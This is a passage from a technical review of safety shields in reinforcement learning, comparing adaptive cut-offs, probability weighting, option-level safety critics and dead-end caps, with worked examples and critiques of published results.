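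The pendulum has two state variables and five possible torques. The theory covers only deterministic systems with a finite list of actions, and the network matches the recursion only on recorded transitions. The definition would be difficult to extend to systems with randomness, because it treats any possible failure as certain. On the wet floor, where even standing still carries a small risk of slipping, every action would have the value 1.

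### Adjusting the cut-off during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a method that adjusts its cut-off based on the agent's record of crashes. It predates the Uncertain Safety Critic, which has the same lead author. ADVICE trains a network to place safe state-action pairs close together and far from unsafe ones. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the five nearest recorded examples and accepts the action if at least K of them are safe. This cut-off, K, starts at 4 and can vary between 3 and 5.

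After each episode, the shield compares the crash rate over the last 3 episodes with the rate over the last 25. It raises K if the 3-episode rate is more than one standard deviation above the 25-episode rate. If 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, the rate is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 · 0.8) = 0.4. The 3-episode rate must then exceed 0.6, so two crashes in the last 3 episodes are enough to raise K.

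The rule for lowering K seems to contain a slip. As printed, it applies only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, because otherwise the lower limit is never above zero. In an example run, however, K drops when the recent crash rate equals the limit, which happens after 25 episodes in a row without a crash. The software presumably also lowers K when the two are equal.

In tests with a simulated car among obstacles, Bethell and colleagues report about half as many crashes with ADVICE as with competing methods. The conservative safety critic reduced crashes only slightly, and they attribute this to the scarcity of failure data. ADVICE took longer, more cautious routes, and its return came close to that of the other methods only when the researchers doubled the time limit.

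Adjusting K may contribute little. In a test of six combinations of window lengths, the number of changes to K ranged from about 2 to 116 in 1,000 episodes, while the number of crashes stayed between 50 and 58. In the combination with the fewest changes, K stayed at its most lenient value nearly the whole time, and the car crashed about 55 times.

The agent needs 1,000 episodes without a shield before the shield can start. Only the step that ends in a collision counts as unsafe, and the shield ignores most of the steps before it. It can therefore allow an action when the car is already going too fast to stop, unless the situation resembles a recorded collision. If no alternative passes, ADVICE executes the action it has just rejected, so an empty mask leaves the agent unprotected. Training took 12 to 24 hours per run, compared with 3 to 5 for the other methods.

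A shield that changes can also disturb learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates as the agent learns. In most of the paper's test environments, the agent had about as many violations as with a reference "oracle" shield, but in three of them, shield updates temporarily lowered the agent's performance.

### A fixed horizon and a fixed margin

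Ju and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps for the critic that predicts when their four-legged robot will fall. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance between success and return. They set the cut-off by hand, at a margin of 0.5 on the predicted safety score.

The margin limits how fast the score may fall. With the paper's settings, the score may lose at most half its distance to the margin in one step. If the margin is 0.5, a score of 0.9 may drop to 0.7, then to 0.6. A score already below the margin has to recover at least half the distance in the next step, so 0.3 has to rise to at least 0.4.

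If the policy's command would break this rule, the shield changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest:

change = shortfall · g / (‖g‖² + σ² / 1000)

The shortfall is how far the predicted score falls below the requirement, and g is the slope of the score with respect to the command. Five critics make the prediction, and σ measures how much they disagree. The formula is differentiable, so training can also push the policy towards commands that need no correction.

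When the predictions disagree, the shield becomes stricter because it averages the most pessimistic ones, but a large disagreement σ also shrinks its correction. For a single command, a disagreement of 0.3 makes practically no difference to the correction when the slope is 1, but nearly halves it when the slope is 0.01. This limits the correction where the score is almost flat and a full correction would be huge, but the robot may be in real danger there.

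On simulated flat and uneven ground, robots with this shield completed more episodes than robots with no shield or with one based on a learned barrier function. Ju and colleagues also compared the critic with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, a system for humanoid robots:

| Measure | Ju and colleagues, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju and colleagues, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
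| False alarms | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

Some caution is warranted with these numbers. The paper also reports critic accuracies of only about 62 and 58 per cent, which don't fit such low error rates, and an appendix lists a horizon of 5 steps instead of 25.

The critic, trained on flat ground, missed more than twice as many falls on uneven ground as on flat ground. Every method also succeeded less often as disturbances became more frequent. Ju and colleagues suggest retraining the critic with data from a real robot, but all their results so far come from simulation.

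## Probabilistic option shielding: weighting actions by safety instead of cutting them off

Every filter described so far has a cut-off, and a small error near it can determine whether the agent moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses no cut-off. Its agent chooses among options, which are short behaviours such as driving to the next junction, rather than single motor commands. The method multiplies each option's probability by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to one. An option with a low estimated chance of being safe becomes less likely but remains possible.

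### Multiplying by safety

The weighting rule comes from Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, who apply it to single actions:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a is safe, so it equals 1 minus the risk. Dividing by P_π(safe | s), the average safety of the policy's actions, rescales the probabilities. For the robot on the wet floor, the rule gives:

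| Action | Estimated risk | Probability before | After weighting | After masking, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Short step | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Long step | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Jump | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |

The robot still averages 22 centimetres of progress, compared with 7.5 under the mask, but its average risk drops only from 0.17 to 0.14. The long step becomes slightly more likely because it is a little safer than the policy's average action.

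Yang and colleagues prove that weighting never makes a policy less safe, as measured by these estimates. It raises the average safety by the variance of the safety estimates divided by the old average, and a variance can't be negative. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and weighting changes nothing.

Weighting actions by safety gives weak protection when the policy strongly prefers a dangerous action. Suppose the policy picks an action that is 20 per cent safe with probability 0.9, and a completely safe one with probability 0.1. Multiplying each probability by the action's safety gives weights of 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 · 1 = 0.10, so the agent still picks the dangerous action with probability 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64 per cent. Its chance of failure drops from 72 to 51 per cent.

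Training can also undo the weighting. In this example the rule multiplies the odds of the dangerous action by 0.2, so a policy that learns to propose it 99.8 per cent of the time will execute it 99 per cent of the time. A mask multiplies the odds by zero, which training cannot offset. To discourage the policy from undoing the weighting, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the weighted policy becomes less safe. In their tests, agents with both the weighting and the penalty had fewer violations than agents with only one. Ascari and colleagues describe no such penalty for their method.

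Yang and colleagues compared their full method with a hard shield on three tasks: collecting stars near fires, a version of Pacman, and car racing. When the safety sensors were perfect, weighting led to about 26 per cent fewer violations and a slightly higher return. But the hard shield filtered the actions and then computed the updates from the unfiltered policy, a mistake that made training unstable in Huang and Ontañón's experiments. Some of the gap may come from that mistake rather than from the hard cut-off.

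Their safety estimates normally cover only the next step. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. However, evaluating the safety rules took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. Ascari and colleagues avoid this slowdown by learning the longer-term estimates.

### The safety of a whole option

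An option is a behaviour that runs for several steps. It consists of the states where it may start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. A high-level policy selects an option, then selects another when that one ends. The driving experiments use four options, one for each compass direction, and each takes the agent to the next junction.

The critic estimates the probability that every step of an option will be safe:

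P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here o is the option, and β(s′) is the probability that it ends on reaching the next state s′. If the option ends, the critic counts only the safety of the current step. Otherwise, it multiplies the current step's safety by the estimated safety of the remaining steps. The critic learns by bootstrapping, with the expression inside the average as its target.

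Suppose crossing the three-step bridge is an option, the safety rules give each step a 0.96 chance of being safe, all estimates start at 0.5, and every update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first crossing gives estimates of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.96 for the three steps. The second gives 0.46, 0.92 and 0.96, and the third gives the correct values of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. This critic can learn the risk of the bridge from three safe crossings because the rules already include the 4 per cent chance of a fall at each step, whereas SQRL's critic needs falls to learn from.

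The recursion has no discount, so a danger late in an option counts as much as one at the beginning. Without a discount, the binary critic of Castellano and colleagues could settle on a useless solution in which every action was unsafe. Ascari and colleagues rule this out by requiring each option to end within a fixed number of steps, N. They prove that the recursion then has exactly one solution and reaches it within N repetitions.

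The high-level policy doesn't appear in the recursion because it only decides which options the agent starts. Once an option is running, the option's own policy chooses the actions. The weighting can therefore change the agent's choices without changing the correct estimates, which removes the mutual dependence between mask and critic. For the same reason, any high-level policy can collect the training data.

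At the slippery rock, for instance, a single visit and return has a safety of 0.96, whatever the agent does next, but this estimate leaves out later visits. An agent that chooses the rock nine times out of ten has a 26.5 per cent chance of falling before it goes home. Weighting reduces this only to 25.7 per cent, because each visit on its own has a safety score close to 1.

An option can also end in an irrecoverable state. In the braking example, holding the speed for half a second takes the car from 30 metres to 20 without a collision. This option would get a perfect safety score, even though every option available afterwards ends in a crash. A critic that estimated risk to the end of the episode would detect this risk at 30 metres. With longer options, the safety score would include more of the later danger, but the agent would have fewer chances to change course.

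Ascari and colleagues also assume that the options and the safety rules are given, and leave learning the options to future work. In their experiments, the rules are correct and the sensors have no noise. If a rule omitted a hazard, the critic would learn that an option passing through it was safe, even after an accident there.

### Driving past a school

LogiCity is a simulated city on a grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for driving from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In half the episodes, chosen at random, it is school time and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or hits a step limit.

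The large map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells and no military zone. On this map, the agent has a 30 per cent chance at each step of having to repeat its previous action, so it can't rely on turning away from pedestrians at the last moment.

Ascari and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps, using ten random seeds. Two of the five baselines chose single actions, one without protection and one with the one-step weighting of Yang and colleagues. The other three chose options, one without protection, one with a reward deduction for each violation, and one with a Lagrangian penalty.

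On the large map, option shielding with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations and soon found the best route. When the critic learned during the task, the agent had 87 per cent fewer violations than the unprotected option agent and 83 per cent fewer than the option agent with a Lagrangian penalty. These were the only two baselines that reliably reached the goal. The other baselines also had few violations, but they didn't learn the task.

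All the methods found a nearly optimal route on the stochastic map, so the comparison there is cleaner:

| Compared with | Fewer violations, pre-trained critic | Fewer violations, critic learned online |
|---|---|---|
| One-step weighting | 98% | 75% |
| Options, reward penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Options, Lagrangian penalty | 99% | 80% |

Even after a large percentage reduction, many violations remain on the large map. In the tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian agent averaged 773 violations and a return of 0.60. If it had about as many violations in the main experiment, an 83 per cent reduction would still leave around 130. The agents with a reward penalty had about 140 in their tuning runs, with a return of zero. On the stochastic map, the chosen Lagrangian agent had 77 violations and a return of 0.72, so the agent with the online critic probably had about 15.

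The figures for the pre-trained critic don't include violations the agent committed while collecting the pre-training data, and Ascari and colleagues don't report how many there were. This matters little if pre-training takes place in a simulator, but for a car pre-trained on real roads, we would need to know the total number of violations.

These experiments also can't show whether weighting is better than a mask. With correct rules, perfect sensors and no random movement, each option on the large map is either certain to be safe or certain to be unsafe, at least if the pedestrians stand still. An exact critic would give every option a 1 or a 0, and weighting would then produce the same policy as a mask. None of the baselines combines the option critic with a threshold. A violation ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, so safety and reward mostly agree, and the agent has little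 incentive to learn to counteract the weighting.

On the stochastic map, the critic may not be fully independent of the high-level policy. Its inputs are the agent's position and whether it is school time, but the next move can also depend on the previous action. Suppose pedestrians stand just above a junction and the agent chooses to turn left. It has a 30 per cent chance of continuing upwards into them if it arrived from below, but no chance if it arrived from the right. The critic's inputs are the same in both cases, so it averages them according to how often each occurs, which depends on the high-level policy. Adding the previous action to the inputs would solve this.

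### A cap on dangerous actions

An older rule keeps dangerous actions possible but limits how often the agent may choose them. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues designed it for tasks with distant rewards and many dead ends, their name for irrecoverable states. They tested it on games including Montezuma's Revenge.

Their security condition says that if an action leads to a dead end with probability of at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability of at most 1 − λ. The agent notices failures but not dead ends, so it can't check this condition directly. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the paper's authors, explain how to replace it with a learned value. The learner receives −1 for entering a failure state and 0 for everything else,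 with no discount. If q*(s, a) is the highest value achievable after action a, any policy that satisfies

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + q*(s, a)

meets the condition. With exact values, −q* is the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour can achieve, so the cap is 1 minus that risk.

The cap for the action that is 20 per cent safe is 0.2. The agent has to give the other 0.8 to the safe action, and its chance of failure drops to 16 per cent. Cutting 0.9 to 0.2 and rescaling would not work, because the dangerous action's probability would then be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67 per cent, far above the cap. The patent application gives a rule for exploration that ignores the original policy and divides each cap by the sum of the caps, so the dangerous action's probability is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 per cent.

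A policy can satisfy all the caps in a state only if they add up to at least 1. If there are only two actions and each has an 80 per cent risk, the caps total 0.4 and no policy can satisfy both. This is equivalent to an empty mask. The exploration rule then picks each action half the time, which exceeds both caps. The caps can always be satisfied if at least one action is completely safe.

The cap can be stricter than the condition it enforces. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) shows that −q* also includes failures that happen by bad luck, without the agent first entering a dead end, and extends the condition to count immediate failures too. The first step onto the bridge has a 4 per cent chance of immediate failure, so the extended condition allows a probability of 0.96. The cap is only 0.885 because it also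 counts slips that may come later.

q* assumes the best possible continuation, so it doesn't depend on the current policy either, but it underestimates the risk for a less careful agent. It also has to be learned. Its values all start at 0, so every cap starts at 1 and the agent begins without protection.

*Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a later use of the cap in language models, where the actions are tokens, the pieces of text a model adds one at a time. The less likely a token is to allow an acceptable text, the lower its cap. In this version, a state counts as a dead end once the probability of a bad result reaches a chosen threshold below 1.

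### Soft and hard rules

For the two actions in the example, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Probability of the dangerous action | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 72% |
| Weighting | 0.64 | 51% |
| Cap | at most 0.20 | at most 16% |
| Mask, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

Weighting is sometimes stricter than the cap. If the policy proposed the dangerous action only 10 per cent of the time, weighting would reduce that to about 2 per cent, while the cap would leave it unchanged. The cap mainly restricts actions that the policy proposes with high probability. It does little about small risks, since it still allows an action with a 10 per cent risk to have a probability of 0.9.

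Weighting handles estimates that are all wrong by a similar factor better than a mask does. If a critic halves its safety estimate for every option, the factor cancels out and the policy stays the same. With risk estimates of 0.115 for the bridge and 0.12 for the harmless detour, a mask at ε = 0.1 allows neither route, but a weighted policy that chose each route half the time would still choose each about half the time. It would then collect the data needed to correct the detour's estimate, whereas a mask can make an overestimate of risk permanent by preventing the agent from trying the action.

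The same leniency applies to options that really are dangerous. Suppose an option has an estimated safety of 0.01, and the policy would otherwise choose it half the time. After weighting, the agent chooses it about once in 100 decisions, so it has a 63 per cent chance of trying it at least once in that many. Trying the option lets the agent find out if it is actually harmless, but the agent will probably fail if the estimate is right.

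A hard rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one fatal and one harmless action, and the limit on failure is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in either room alone is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. The shield sees only the room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

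Heck and colleagues propose shields that take the agent's history into account. One kind adds up the risk the agent has already taken and, once the total exceeds the limit, allows only the safest actions. It blocked few actions in their tests, but its safety guarantee is weak. Another starts strict and gradually permits more of the situations it has on record, while keeping the total risk within the limit. It needs a model of the environment and may need a very large record before it becomes permissive.
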